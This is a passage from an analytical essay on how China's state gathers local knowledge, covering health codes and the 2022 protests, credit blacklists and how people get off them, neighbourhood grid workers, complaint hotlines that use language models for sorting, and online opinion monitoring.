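The red codes did not end the dispute either. In July several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them. The authorities announced a repayment plan soon afterwards, consistent with a popular jingle that says big disturbances bring big resolutions.

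### The protests of November 2022

Pressure on local officials grew that autumn. The Omicron variant spread more easily than earlier ones, and the party was about to hold its five-yearly congress. In mid-October the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, ran a series of editorials warning officials not to relax. Thornton writes that many places responded with excessively strict controls.

On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people and injured nine. The city had been under restrictions for about three months. Local officials partly blamed the residents' weak ability to rescue themselves, but many Chinese believed that COVID-19 barriers had slowed the residents' escape and the fire engines. Within days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship. They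 demanded an end to lockdowns and constant testing, and some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

On 7 December the central government abandoned much of its zero-COVID policy. People with mild infections could isolate at home, and most public places no longer had to check health codes or test results. The protests may have hastened the change, but the virus was already spreading beyond the reach of testing, so it is hard to say by how much.

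The code's errors alone do not explain the anger. It had most of the same faults in 2020, when a Chinese think-tank researcher surveyed nearly 6,000 people and more than 90 per cent expressed high confidence in it. Some may have answered cautiously, but many of Liu's interviewees also wanted stricter checks. China had few infections then, and a green code usually let people live normally. By late 2022 the same system came with daily tests and repeated confinement.

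The zero-COVID policy is the stronger explanation. It treated every infection as an emergency, so even perfectly accurate software would have confined many people who had done nothing risky. The fire that set off the protests raised concerns about physical barriers, which a city can put up without any algorithm.

Officials' incentives made the policy harsher. An official could lose his job over an outbreak but was seldom punished for confining healthy people, so flagging 17,000 residents to find one infection could seem worthwhile. But the centre had created those incentives, and its October editorials strengthened them. Replacing local officials with software would not have helped if the software had followed the same priorities.

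The code still added to the problem by making restrictions easy to impose. A district could confine a whole building before dawn without sending anyone to the door. The Zhengzhou scandal also weakened the belief that the colours reflected medical risk. Even the nationalist commentator Hu Xijin warned that such misuse could threaten the legitimacy of the anti-COVID effort.

### What became of the codes and their data

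The separate national travel-tracking app closed in December 2022, and Guangdong province withdrew its health code in February 2023. On 2 March 2023 the city of Wuxi deleted a billion pieces of personal data from its system while an outside auditor and a notary watched. Delegates to the national legislature and its advisory body proposed that other governments delete or anonymise theirs, but Thornton found that few places had followed Wuxi's example. The risk of keeping the data was already clear. In August 2022 a hacker had offered to sell what he said were the details of 48.5 million users of Shanghai's code for $4,000.

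Some local governments found new uses for the technology. Suzhou had tried in September 2020 to add a "civilisation code" that scored residents on behaviour such as volunteering and driving, but ended the trial after three days of public criticism. Shanghai removed the COVID-19 functions from its app and kept almost everything else. Guangdong introduced a residence code that links a person's identity number and address and lets them into libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton warns that officials could use it to keep unwanted people out of public places, but gives no example of officials doing so.

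## Why did China's credit blacklists catch the wrong people, and how do they get off?

China's credit blacklists are official lists of people and companies that a court or government agency says have disobeyed a judgment or broken a law. Other agencies and firms may then refuse them plane tickets, loans, permits or jobs. In most of the documented mistakes, a person or a policy put the wrong name on the list, and the mistake did more harm because computers then sent it to other agencies and firms.

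### There is no national score

The Chinese government has built up files on whether people and companies obey the law. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021) explains that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. Speakers in European parliaments have described a score that goes up and down with everything a citizen does, an idea Vincent Brussee calls more bogeyman than reality in *China's social credit score*, an article for the German research institute MERICS.

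Some cities do score their residents. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI, counts 19 such schemes among about 330 cities. Companies may be closer to having a national rating, since the State Council published a plan in April 2026 for a unified evaluation of their credit, according to Lexis China (2026).

Each blacklist is separate, and a different body decides who goes on it. These five come from an official table of blacklists for 2024.

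| List | Who is on it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment defaulters | People and companies that fail to obey a court judgment | Courts |
| Unpaid wages | Employers with serious wage debts to migrant workers | Labour departments |
| Public procurement | Suppliers under a ban of one to three years | Finance departments |
| Military service | Conscripts who refuse to serve and soldiers who desert | Conscription offices |
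| Market regulation | Companies that fail to publish required information for three years, among others | Market regulators |

The courts' list began in 2013 and had 13 million names by early 2019.

### How one listing spreads

A 2018 notice from the state planning commission and the central bank quotes Xi Jinping's aim that anyone untrustworthy in one place should face restrictions everywhere. To do this, many agencies agree to penalise the people on one agency's list, a practice called joint punishment. A 2018 agreement on patent offenders had 38 signatories, including the aviation regulator, the national railway company and the Communist Youth League.

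The Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules require a court to issue a written decision with reasons, signed by its president, to put someone on the courts' list. The court then enters the name in a national database and notifies government agencies, banks, industry associations and credit bureaus, which use the listing when they consider loans, permits, subsidies and public contracts. By November 2017 the courts had blocked purchases of 8.7 million plane tickets and 3.4 million fast-train tickets and kept more than 170,000 people out of senior company posts, according to China Daily's *More than 170,000 defaulters banned from senior management positions in China* (2017).

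The court is supposed to deliver its decision to the person concerned, but some people learn of it when they try to book a ticket. Vanek Smith and Garcia, of the American podcast The Indicator, describe how Lao Duan, from Shanxi province, tried to buy a fast-train ticket to Beijing and read on the screen that he was on the court's list. Railway staff know nothing about the lawsuit behind such a refusal, so they can't judge an excuse, whereas guards who checked health codes could at least let in a neighbour they knew.

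### Stolen names and unpayable debts

When an affordable housing programme disqualified Feng Liming in 2018, he found that fraudsters had registered two companies in his name, one of which owed 3 million yuan in tax. He spent a year trying in vain to prove his innocence, according to The World of Chinese (2019). Somebody had accepted a stolen identity, and linked records then carried the false information to a housing office that had no part in the mistake. This could happen even if the computers matched Feng's identity number perfectly.

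Computers can also match records wrongly. An official plan for the credit system, *2024—2025年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, told agencies to deal with duplicate identity codes for organisations, including codes shared by several organisations. A company with a shared code could receive another company's bad record. But Brussee, in *China's digital paradox*, describes the credit system as fragmented and almost entirely dependent on people and simple digital records, so most errors are more likely to come from clerks than from algorithms.

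David Kong went broke when his publishing venture collapsed, leaving him with debts of about $240,000, and a court blacklisted him in 2015, according to Fortune (2019). Dai's *Life as one of China's 13 million 'deadbeats' means slow trains* describes a business trip to Chongqing on which Kong spent more than 30 hours on a slow train because he couldn't take a three-hour flight. The restrictions were meant to make him pay, but they also made it harder for him to earn money.

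Under the original 2013 rules, courts could list only people who were able to pay. If Kong had no money, the court misjudged his finances or did not check them. The 2017 rules made it easier to list people who cannot pay. Ability to pay is still a condition for listing someone for refusing to pay, but not for listing on five other grounds, such as failing to report assets properly or breaking a ban on luxury spending. A court can therefore legally list a bankrupt trader who fills in the asset report badly.

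### Payments, apologies and visiting rights

The investigative journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case to a man he had accused of extortion. Liu told Marketplace, an American radio programme, that he had wired the money he owed to the wrong account and that nobody at the court told him before it blacklisted him. After he corrected the mistake, the judge asked for at least another thousand dollars, and Liu stayed on the list. The first error was his own, but a phone call from a court clerk could have fixed it.

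In another case, the lawyer Li Xiaolin could not buy a plane ticket in 2016 because of a 2015 court order that he believed he had dealt with (Human Rights Watch, 2017). *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (Wang, 2017) reports that the court had found his apology "insincere". A fixed rule would have required only that he apologise, but the court had discretion and used it to keep him off planes because of how he apologised.

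The penalties have so little to do with the offence because of policy. In Chengdu, a single mother could not make certain expensive purchases because a court had ruled that she was denying her former husband his visiting rights (Sixth Tone's *Lawsuit Bans Single Mom From Trains, Planes*). The legal scholar Yongxi Chen argues in *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence* (2024) that punishments under the credit system put deterrence ahead of how much a person is to blame. Better data would not help in such cases, because the system is working as intended.

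Local governments caused trouble mainly by inventing offences, as with Suzhou's short-lived "civilisation code". The evidence that they used blacklists against critics is weaker. Liu and Li, whose cases human rights groups cite most, were both on the courts' list, and Liu's case began with a private lawsuit.

### Getting off the courts' list

Someone who disputes a listing applies in writing to the court that is enforcing the judgment. The applicant can argue that the listing was never justified, that its details are wrong, or that the court should already have deleted it. The court has 15 days to decide and, if it agrees, three working days to correct it. If it refuses, the applicant has ten days to appeal to the next higher court, which has another 15 days to decide. The listing stays in force throughout, so even if everyone meets the deadlines, a mistake can last about six weeks after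 the first complaint.

Debtors who pay should not have to apply, because the court must delete their names within three working days. It must do the same if two searches of an online asset database find nothing to seize and the creditor cannot suggest where else to look. The creditor can also have the debtor removed if the court agrees. This gives some weight to the judgement of the person who probably knows the debtor best.

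People with a fixed-term listing cannot use any of these routes. A fixed term is the usual penalty under the five grounds for listing that do not require the debtor to be able to pay. It normally lasts two years, and a court can add up to three more for serious violence or repeated misconduct. If the debtor pays during that time, the court may delete the listing early but does not have to.

Most other lists now follow the credit-repair measures that took effect on 1 April 2026. Credit repair is a free service that ends the display and use of a bad record after the person or company has put the matter right. The applicant uploads proof and a signed promise to Credit China, a government website, which forwards them to the body that made the record. That body has three working days to accept the application and seven more to decide, or seventeen in a complicated case.

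How soon someone may apply to have a record removed depends on the offence. Credit China normally does not display minor offences. It displays ordinary ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. The offender can apply after the minimum period, and the site removes the record automatically after the maximum.

### Why copies survive

A name removed at the source can remain elsewhere. Ministries keep their own databases, and the 2026 measures allow but do not require them to follow the same procedure. Private credit firms that take data from Credit China must keep it up to date, and officials can cut off their access if they don't, but by then a lender may already have seen the old record. Courts may also publish defaulters' names in newspapers and on television, and updating a database does not remove those notices.

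In Beijing, when a company cleared a penalty that had resulted from an inspection, the bad inspection result used to stay on display. The city now removes both records together, according to CCTV News (2026).

The state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) explains that a successful repair changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired" but never deletes the history. The newspaper also warns of agents who charge high fees for this free service or forge official documents. People with bad records are easy targets because few of them can tell which copy of a record is blocking a loan.

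### Fewer new listings

The courts' list shrank for the first time in 2024. Courts added 2.46 million listings that year, 23 per cent fewer than in 2023, and removed 2.82 million, according to an article on the brokerage Webull's site. In 2025 they added 2.34 million and removed 2.67 million. These figures count listings, so someone who loses three cases may appear three times.

A change in whom courts list explains the decline better than greater compliance by debtors does. According to the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 work report, courts no longer list people who truly have no assets, and they give a grace period to those who are willing to pay and may be able to. Many of the earlier listings were therefore probably of people like Kong. A senior enforcement official at the court told China Daily that the decline was a "positive signal" that enforcement was working. But according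 to the same report, voluntary compliance with civil judgments rose by only 2.7 percentage points in 2025, while the number of enforcement cases that courts completed rose by almost 16 per cent.

Courts still punish people who cheat. In 2025 they convicted 4,461 people of refusing to obey judgments (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report*).

### More discretion or finer rules?

Judges have regained some discretion. The court's work report describes a food supplier in Anhui province whose creditor went to court to enforce a debt. The judges decided that the company could recover, arranged a settlement and let it keep trading, and the company repaid all 9 million yuan on time. That kind of decision requires local knowledge. Another debtor persuaded a court to lift his spending ban for medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble. Because the court chose both cases for its own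 report, they don't show how often judges use this discretion well.

Outside the courts, the central government has mostly replaced discretion with finer rules. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office barred agencies and local governments from creating blacklists or punishments without a basis in law or central policy. Cities like Suzhou thus lost the freedom they had used to score trivial behaviour. In April 2026 the planning commission and other departments issued a catalogue of 13 kinds of information that may go on a credit record and 14 permitted punishments, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Central policy can still add a political offence, as it did with the list of people who refuse military service.

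Some repairs now involve no official. Under a central bank notice of December 2025, the national credit database automatically hid overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from the previous six years if the borrower had repaid them by the end of March 2026. The reason for falling behind made no difference, so a careless borrower who repaid three overdue debts of 9,000 yuan could have them all hidden, while someone who missed a single payment of 15,000 yuan because of cancer could not. But a rule this simple can help many people without queues or bribes. Beijing has also automated some removals, such as when a company files a missing annual report. In the first half of 2026, 285,000 businesses there repaired their records, either automatically or by other means.

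Tax offenders still have to settle their debts and apply if they want to leave their list early. Of the 12,028 that came off the list in the first nine months of 2026, only 1,219 left early this way, paying 1.36 billion yuan in total, according to the Xinhua report *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (刘, 2026). Most of the others presumably reached the end of their term. Tax offices now explain how to apply when they list an offender, instead of waiting to be asked.

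It is safest to correct an error before anyone has copied it. Economic Information Daily (2026) reports that a new blacklist for serious financial offences, in force since 1 October 2026, requires regulators to warn people and hear their defence before listing them. Someone like Feng could then report a stolen identity while there was only one record to correct, if the warning reached him and the official believed him.

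## Can neighbourhood grids and complaint hotlines supply local knowledge?

China collects local knowledge on a huge scale by sending workers around neighbourhoods with phones and encouraging residents to call a complaints hotline. Both methods reveal many everyday problems, such as broken street lamps and unheated flats, but are less likely to reveal those that local officials want to hide or that residents are afraid to mention.

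### How a district becomes a set of grids

Grid management divides a city into small areas and makes named people responsible for knowing what happens in each. Beijing's Dongcheng district began it in 2004. *Grid Management* (Minxin Pei, 2021) describes the version most cities adopted. Districts contain subdistricts, which contain communities, which contain grids of about 1,000 residents each, in 300 to 500 households. In the countryside the smallest unit is usually a hamlet.

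Dongcheng assigned seven people to each grid, including a police officer, a judicial officer and a fire warden. It also gave code numbers to 168,339 public objects, such as toilets, street lamps and bins, so workers could report exactly which lamp had failed.

Zhoushan, a city in Zhejiang, started a different experiment in 2007. It divided families into groups of 100 to 150 and gave each group a team to provide public services. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, argues that central leaders wavered between Dongcheng's emphasis on stability and Zhoushan's on services. Local governments had to guess what the leaders wanted, and most built grids that resembled the bureaucracy above them.

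The same visit by a grid worker can provide welfare to a family and help the state maintain stability. In Nanjing an elderly man, Mr Ji, told his grid worker that he could barely afford treatment for his mentally ill son, who he feared might hurt the neighbours. The worker checked the story, spoke to community leaders and legal specialists, and helped find a hospital that would treat the son fairly cheaply. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China*, an essay in Made in China Journal, warns against dismissing such services as a cover for surveillance.

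### What happens to a report

Grid workers record who lives in each home, where residents work, which shops have opened and what might cause trouble. The city of Jianyang in Sichuan gives them 135 tasks, ranging from fire safety and food hygiene to public opinion and labour disputes. Workers enter what they find into an app, which sends it to the subdistrict or township platform. From there it can go to the district and then the city. A grid management centre assigns each problem to a department.

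The software also connects these workers to other sources of information. By 2017 Fuzhou had linked seven platforms, including video surveillance, hotlines, and separate apps for grid workers and residents, as Thornton describes in *When Grid Meets Web*. In Suzhou, grid workers send what they hear about disputes and crime to the district platform and the local police at the same time.

Dongcheng's working rule was that trivial conflicts should stay within the grid, ordinary disputes within the community, and complicated ones within the subdistrict. This makes sense for a quarrel over a parking space, which neighbours can settle better than a city department. But it also gives local officials a respectable reason to withhold bad news from their superiors, as they often did before grids existed.

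The platforms have technical problems too. Mittelstaedt found that management centres often receive faulty or incomplete data, or cannot share it with the departments that need it. Grid workers also have little legal authority. Pei notes that they are contractors for neighbourhood or village committees, and that residents often resist letting them into their homes.

### Shenzhen's data workers

Millions of migrants in Shenzhen are missing from the city's household registers. In 2013 the city launched a programme called Weaving the Net to track them through the buildings they lived in. It divided the city into 18,000 grids, about twice as many as in 2007, and gave every building an identification number. By 2020 it had recruited about 16,000 community data workers (Zhao and Douglas-Jones 2022, *Weaving the Net*).

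Grid workers go door to door with a phone and record identity numbers, jobs, rental contracts and safety hazards. They also keep in touch with landlords and shopkeepers on WeChat. One worker wrote online that "no one in the grid would report voluntarily", so the job meant walking around every day. A supervisor checked the results each month and fined workers 300 yuan if they had missed three residents.

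Zhao and Douglas-Jones found that applicants did not necessarily need to know the neighbourhood. One Shenzhen district wanted graduates under 35. Many recruits were newcomers to the city, on contracts of one to three years, and they earned about half the average local salary. But 45 of the 88 job advertisements that Mittelstaedt collected from around the country had household registration requirements, which suggests many places preferred locals.

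A database can keep only part of what a grid worker learns. It can store a tenant's name and phone number, but a worker who has known a family for years may also notice that the father has stopped going to work. When that worker leaves, the successor gets the record but doesn't know the family. Pei reports that turnover among grid workers is high.

Some cities make more use of people who already know their neighbours. Tang (2019), in *Grid Governance in China's Urban Middle-class Neighbourhoods*, found that grids recruited resident volunteers and drew on the influence of retired officials and professionals to settle conflicts. Lee and Zhang saw officials use similar ties with retirees to calm protests. Grid software can record that such a volunteer ended a dispute, but the residents listened because of who the volunteer was.

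### Has technology saved labour?

In January 2021 the party praised the country's 4.5 million grid workers for their part in controlling COVID-19. That is more than twice the number of uniformed police, which The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts at about 2 million. But the grid worker figure overstates how much labour was added, because many local governments gave the title to people they already had. In Dazhou, Sichuan, only 3 per cent of grid workers were paid and full-time.

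Pei calculates that employing one full-time worker for each of the 1.4 million grids, at 3,000 yuan a month, would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, about 4 per cent of what local governments spend on public security. The central government provided no dedicated funding, which helps to explain the renaming.

Cameras and sensors now do some of the monitoring. In Beijing's Haidian district, they can reportedly detect smoke, overcrowding and speeding vehicles. But a camera outside a building cannot show how many tenants share a flat or whether their rental contract is genuine. Shenzhen hired people to ask about both for its database.

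The city later shifted some of this work to people it did not employ. *From Social Management to Mobilisation*, an article on Shenzhen's grids, explains that standard addresses allowed landlords, building supervisors and property managers to collect more of the information. This reduces the number of visits grid workers must make, but somebody still has to gather the facts, and a landlord who has put too many tenants in a flat has good reason to leave some of them unreported.

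Interviewed by Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei rejects the idea that high technology saves the police money. He says cameras need constant cleaning because China is dusty, and the equipment needs regular upgrades. Liu (2021), in *Old Regime, New Tech*, found a similar pattern in pandemic control. A shop could print its health-code poster on half a sheet of paper, but during one outbreak Guangzhou deployed more than 10,000 teams, each with a volunteer, a police officer and a medical worker.

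Technology has probably reduced the work needed for each record but increased the total work, because officials ask for more records once they can store and search them. Nobody has measured this directly, and the pandemic would have required many extra workers under any system. Still, Shenzhen, one of China's most technologically advanced cities, built one of the country's largest teams of grid workers.

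A ruler may also have political reasons to keep so many people involved. In *China's Sentinel State*, an interview with Parete (2024), Pei argues that a single large secret police force could threaten the party, so China spreads surveillance across several agencies and many civilians. He estimates that the country has up to 15 million informants. About 3 per cent of reports from the most numerous type of informant concern dissidents and other political enemies, and the rest concern what is happening in society more generally.

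### When reporting crowds out knowing

In Chonggang township, Ningxia, each grid worker must visit at least ten households and report at least one incident every week. In a grid of 300 households, a worker who met only this minimum would take 30 weeks to visit every household once. Visits that infrequent can keep a register roughly up to date but would hardly let the worker get to know people.

The reporting quota does more harm. In a hypothetical grid with five real problems a year, a worker who must file 52 reports will have to fill the other 47 with padding. Pei, citing a 2020 article by the Chinese scholar Liu Rui, writes that 90 per cent of grid reports in the countryside are trivial or useless. He adds that workers sometimes report false information to meet their quotas.

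Local scoring systems encourage grid workers to put paperwork ahead of helping residents. The township of Ziyan gives its workers up to 80 points out of 100 for information and statistics and only 10 for what residents think of them. A worker who spends an afternoon helping one family may therefore score worse than a colleague who spends it filling in forms. In Shuangluo, another township, residents' awareness and satisfaction count for 40 points.

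In December 2023 the central government's cyberspace commission issued guidance against "formalism at the fingertips", meaning work done for show on official apps and in chat groups. It told agencies to stop burdening grassroots staff with needless check-ins, points rankings and demands for proof that they had done a task. Pei had described similar busywork two years earlier, including paperwork and social media posts that did nothing to improve services.

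The campaign is good evidence that the burden was widespread, since the party had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault in its own administration, but it does not show how much local knowledge was lost. Some of the records protect residents, because a photograph of a repaired drain is harder to fake than a tick in a box. But when staff must photograph every visit, they have less time to talk to the people they are visiting.

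Deleting apps will help only if superiors also demand fewer reports. If a county closes its app but still requires every grid to report an incident each week, grid workers will submit the same padded reports by spreadsheet. To get better reports, the county would have to accept that a grid worker with nothing to report may be doing the job well.

### The route of a complaint

Hotlines avoid the quota problem because residents decide what to report. People in Chinese cities can dial 12345 about almost any public service. Beijing rebuilt its local administration around this number in January 2019, in a reform called Swift Response to Public Complaints.

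If the heating fails in a block of flats and a resident calls the hotline, it sends the case to the local authorities, a city department or the heating company, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Pioneers Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2024). The time allowed ranges from a few hours for an emergency to about two weeks for a complicated problem. Afterwards the caller is asked whether the problem has been solved and whether the result was satisfactory.

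The city uses the answers to score local offices on how often they respond, resolve the problem and satisfy the caller (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). This gives residents a small part of the power that superiors normally hold over officials' careers. It also helps with the principal-agent problem, because the city hears about a cold building from someone who lives in it.

Beijing's 12345 hotline handled 24.195 million requests in 2024, or about 66,000 a day, in a city of some 21 million permanent residents. Nearly 87 per cent came by phone, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the total rose to about 25 million in 2025. The hotline also takes questions and suggestions, so these figures overstate the number of problems.

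### Are the problems solved?

The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024) reports that the share of problems resolved rose from 53 to 96.7 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and satisfaction rose from 65 to 97.3 per cent. Some of this improvement is probably real, since offices that had ignored complaints now had a strong reason to deal with them. If the 2024 resolution rate covers all requests, about 800,000 went unresolved that year.

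The city government's published figures on its own reform are hard to check. When China automated its air monitors, researchers could compare the new readings with what cities had reported before, but no instrument measures whether an office has dealt fairly with a complaint about a noisy restaurant. Researchers could instead submit test complaints, as Chen, Pan and Xu did with county governments, and see how the offices respond.

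The scores also give offices a reason to placate callers without fixing the problem. Instead of repairing a broken lift, an official can plead with the caller for a good rating and promise to repair it later. As with payments to protesters, persistent callers may get more than patient neighbours with better claims.

The city can learn little from scores this high about which offices are better. If two offices each handle 1,000 complaints and resolve 97 and 96 per cent of them, they differ by ten complaints. A few unreasonable demands, or a few successful pleas for good ratings, could reverse their ranking. An office may also receive complaints it has no power to resolve, such as one about a developer who went bankrupt before finishing a building.

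### Sorting calls with language models

The hotlines now use artificial intelligence. Wang (2024), in *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness*, mentions it among the technologies Beijing uses to modernise its service. In 2025 some Chinese cities began using large language models, including DeepSeek's, to summarise calls and suggest which office should handle them.

Language models are well suited to sorting hotline calls. A model can recognise that "brown water", "rusty taps" and "my washing came out orange" may all refer to one broken pipe. It can also compare thousands of calls from different districts, which no grid worker could do. If the model sends a case to the wrong office, that office has every reason to send it back, so the city can find and correct such mistakes.

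A mistake about what the caller means is harder to notice. An old woman who complains every week about noise upstairs may be lonely, or may be hearing a neighbour beat his wife. A good operator might ask another question, and a language model could too if its designers allowed it. But if the city judges the system mainly on how quickly it closes calls, both the operator and the model will tend to record "noise" and move on.

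Sorting requests faster does not give the receiving office more money or staff, and someone still has to visit the flat and negotiate with the heating company. It may also increase the workload, since people make more requests when it is easy to do so.

### Why a ruler should worry when complaints stop

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that communist rulers learned a great deal from complaints because citizens made them voluntarily. Unlike an informant's report, which covers what the police want to know, a complaint shows what matters to the person making it. It also shows some trust, since few people write to a government they expect to ignore them. A fall in complaints can therefore be a sign that people are losing trust in the government. Dimitrov found that complaints in communist Bulgaria declined in the late 1980s, shortly before the regime fell.

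Beijing's total of 25 million requests a year is hard to interpret by itself, although by this reasoning it should reassure the city's leaders. The total can rise because residents trust the hotline more, services have got worse or the city has advertised it, and can fall because officials have fixed the heating or people have given up complaining.

Separate evidence can help show whether complaints fell because problems were fixed or because people stopped trusting the hotline. If complaints about cold flats fall while temperature sensors show warmer flats, the repairs probably worked. But if complaints about unpaid wages fall while more workers protest in the street, workers have probably lost trust in the hotline. A city that judges its offices by the number of complaints, however, gives them a reason to discourage callers, which makes the numbers unreliable.

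Some people have good reasons never to call a complaint hotline. A migrant in an illegally divided flat may keep quiet about dangerous wiring, because an inspector could close the flat and leave the tenants homeless. Others will call about dust from a building site but not mention that the developer is a friend of the local party secretary, because the hotline may pass the complaint to the office the secretary runs.

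People also hesitate to report on one another. In 2017 Zhejiang province introduced Safe Zhejiang, an app that let residents send information to a command centre. Thornton cites a December 2017 Wall Street Journal article reporting that Chinese people were balking at using such apps to inform on their neighbours.

The grids make complaining riskier. Chonggang's rules require grid workers to visit petitioners every week, along with drug users and members of banned religious groups. Workers must visit "key petitioners" every day, and face penalties if their poor work leads to a group petition or protest. Neighbours who see these visits learn that the state may treat a persistent complaint as a threat, even though it welcomes a call about a broken lift.

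## Can online monitoring warn an autocracy of unrest?

People who would never call a government hotline may still complain to their friends online, and Chinese officials pay companies to read these posts. This monitoring can often detect a strike a day before it starts. It works less well once people are afraid to post, and alerts often go first to local officials who would rather their superiors did not see them.

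### Who sells the warnings

China's opinion-monitoring industry grew out of a scandal in 2007, when parents looking for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions. Censors could not keep up with the anger online. By 2008 state media, technology companies and universities were selling monitoring services, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). Five years later local governments made up 57 per cent of the clients. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that government and party offices budgeted more than $6.6 billion for monitoring and guiding online opinion in 2020.

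ChinaFile's *Message Control* describes what these offices buy, based on some 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to 2020. A court in Tibet wanted software that covered at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums and collected posts minute by minute from WeChat and Weibo, a site similar to Twitter. The propaganda department of the city of Fuzhou asked for news of accidents, demonstrations and petitions, attacks on the party committee, and anything else that might hurt the city's reputation.

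One buyer listed five events that should trigger an alert: a surge in reposts, a sensitive keyword, a post by an influential user, activity on a site where trouble had started before, and a politically sensitive anniversary. Analysts check what the software flags, then notify the client by phone, text message or WeChat. One Beijing district asked that at least 80 per cent of its early warnings be accurate.

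In an emergency, a monitoring company also sends running reports and advice. Li Wenliang, a doctor whom Wuhan police had punished for warning about COVID-19, died in February 2020. Within hours, one such company, Warming High-Tech, was drafting a report for the central authorities on the public's grief and anger. The company advised them to praise Li's contribution and shut down rumours.

Most buyers of online monitoring want to know what people are saying about them in particular. About 40 offices in Beijing have each sought their own system, and government bodies rarely share the results.

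### A county office at work

In the summer of 2022, researchers spent three months in a county-level cyberspace office in eastern China, where seven employees monitored a district of more than half a million people. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu 2024) describes how the staff began each morning by opening a commercial monitoring program and reading the posts it had highlighted. The office chose the keywords, which included the names of local leaders, universities and landmarks, as well as the euphemisms and sound-alike words people use to get past censors.

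The office had no authority to order a platform to delete anything, so it used a chat group of nearly 100 people, mostly staff on loan from other offices, who all reported a post at once as if they were ordinary users. In one week they targeted 301 posts and got 286 removed. Most of their targets were complaints about local matters that did not interest Beijing, and when people mocked the new mayor's taste in clothes, the director told everyone to drop their other work.

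The office sent summaries of its findings to higher levels. But its staff tried to get rid of problems before their superiors noticed them, because a post that a superior found first made the office look incompetent. The prefecture that Pan and Chen studied had withheld complaints about itself in much the same way, without such software.

### Can posts predict a strike?

The best evidence that monitoring can work comes from *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017), which compared 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 with large protests and strikes covered by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington. Users in a prefecture wrote an average of 2.5 posts containing strike-related words on an ordinary day and 48 on the day before a strike. As a check, the researchers looked at coal mine accidents, which nobody can announce in advance, and found no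 rise in posts the day before.

Qin and colleagues then tested a crude alarm that went off whenever anyone in a prefecture used a strike keyword. Over three years and 316 prefectures, it would have given a day's notice of 115 out of 130 strikes. It would also have gone off on nearly a third of all days, about 900 times for every strike it caught. Even so, they estimated that one person could read the posts behind every alarm, for the whole country and all three years, in 2,080 hours, or about one working year. When they read the posts from the 100 busiest cases, they found 23 of the strikes on their list and 14 that were not.

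The researchers ran this test only on strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations, because censors were less likely to have deleted those posts. The signal was weaker for violent clashes with the authorities, which averaged 3.4 posts the day before, compared with 0.7 on an ordinary day. A government that can read deleted posts should do better than they did, but Chinese users have since had many more years to learn caution.

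Chengdu acted on such a warning in 2013. Weibo users had called for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a plant making paraxylene, an industrial chemical. The city made that weekend working days and required students to be in school. Only a few hundred people came, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000. Chengdu had contained the protest, but residents still objected to the plant.

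Posts were less useful for identifying corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials later charged with corruption to 480 similar officials who were not. Between seven and two months before the charge, an average of 3.9 posts linked a charged official's name to corruption, against 0.4 for the others. But if investigators had looked into everyone with at least one such post, they would have examined 192 people, of whom 67, or 35 per cent, were later charged. That is hardly better than the 29 per cent expected from picking names in the sample at random, and they would have missed the other 133 charged officials. A few notorious officials probably account for most of the difference in the averages.

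### What deletion and fear remove

Posts that warn a government of a protest can also help the protest grow. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that social media did much to spread protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. A government therefore has a reason to delete the posts its analysts most want to read.

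An office that deletes a post has still seen it. But the centre loses information when a county removes a complaint before anyone higher up has seen it, and when users decide that posting is pointless or dangerous. The second loss may have built up over years. In the data from 2009 to 2013, people who wrote about protests went on posting about as much as everyone else, which suggests that few were frightened off or shut out. By 2022 Zhang and colleagues thought that few dissenting voices were left on Chinese social media.

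Propaganda also distorts what online monitoring picks up. In 2019 Beijing's high court sought 10,000 Weibo accounts for its paid commenters and a system that could publish 5,000 posts an hour. Other offices monitoring public opinion would count those posts as genuine unless they knew which accounts were fake. The journalism scholar Yong Hu argues in *Yuqing (public sentiment)* that the monitoring system has moved from gathering public opinion to fabricating it, and has buried real conflicts in the process.

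### Models that learn from censored speech

Some writers expected machine learning to solve this problem for dictators. The historian Yuval Harari predicted that concentrating information in one place, a handicap for autocracies in the twentieth century, could become their advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) replied that AI could make rulers' mistakes worse. Officials distort figures that affect their careers, and a model trained on those figures reproduces the distortion. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but critics there are freer to point out the damage.

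If officials in one district hide protests, a model trained on past reports will rate the district as calm. The centre then sends fewer inspectors, hears of even fewer protests and trains the next model on data that make the district look even calmer. Farrell (2023), one of the essay's three authors, concedes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that the essay made plausible claims but did not prove them.

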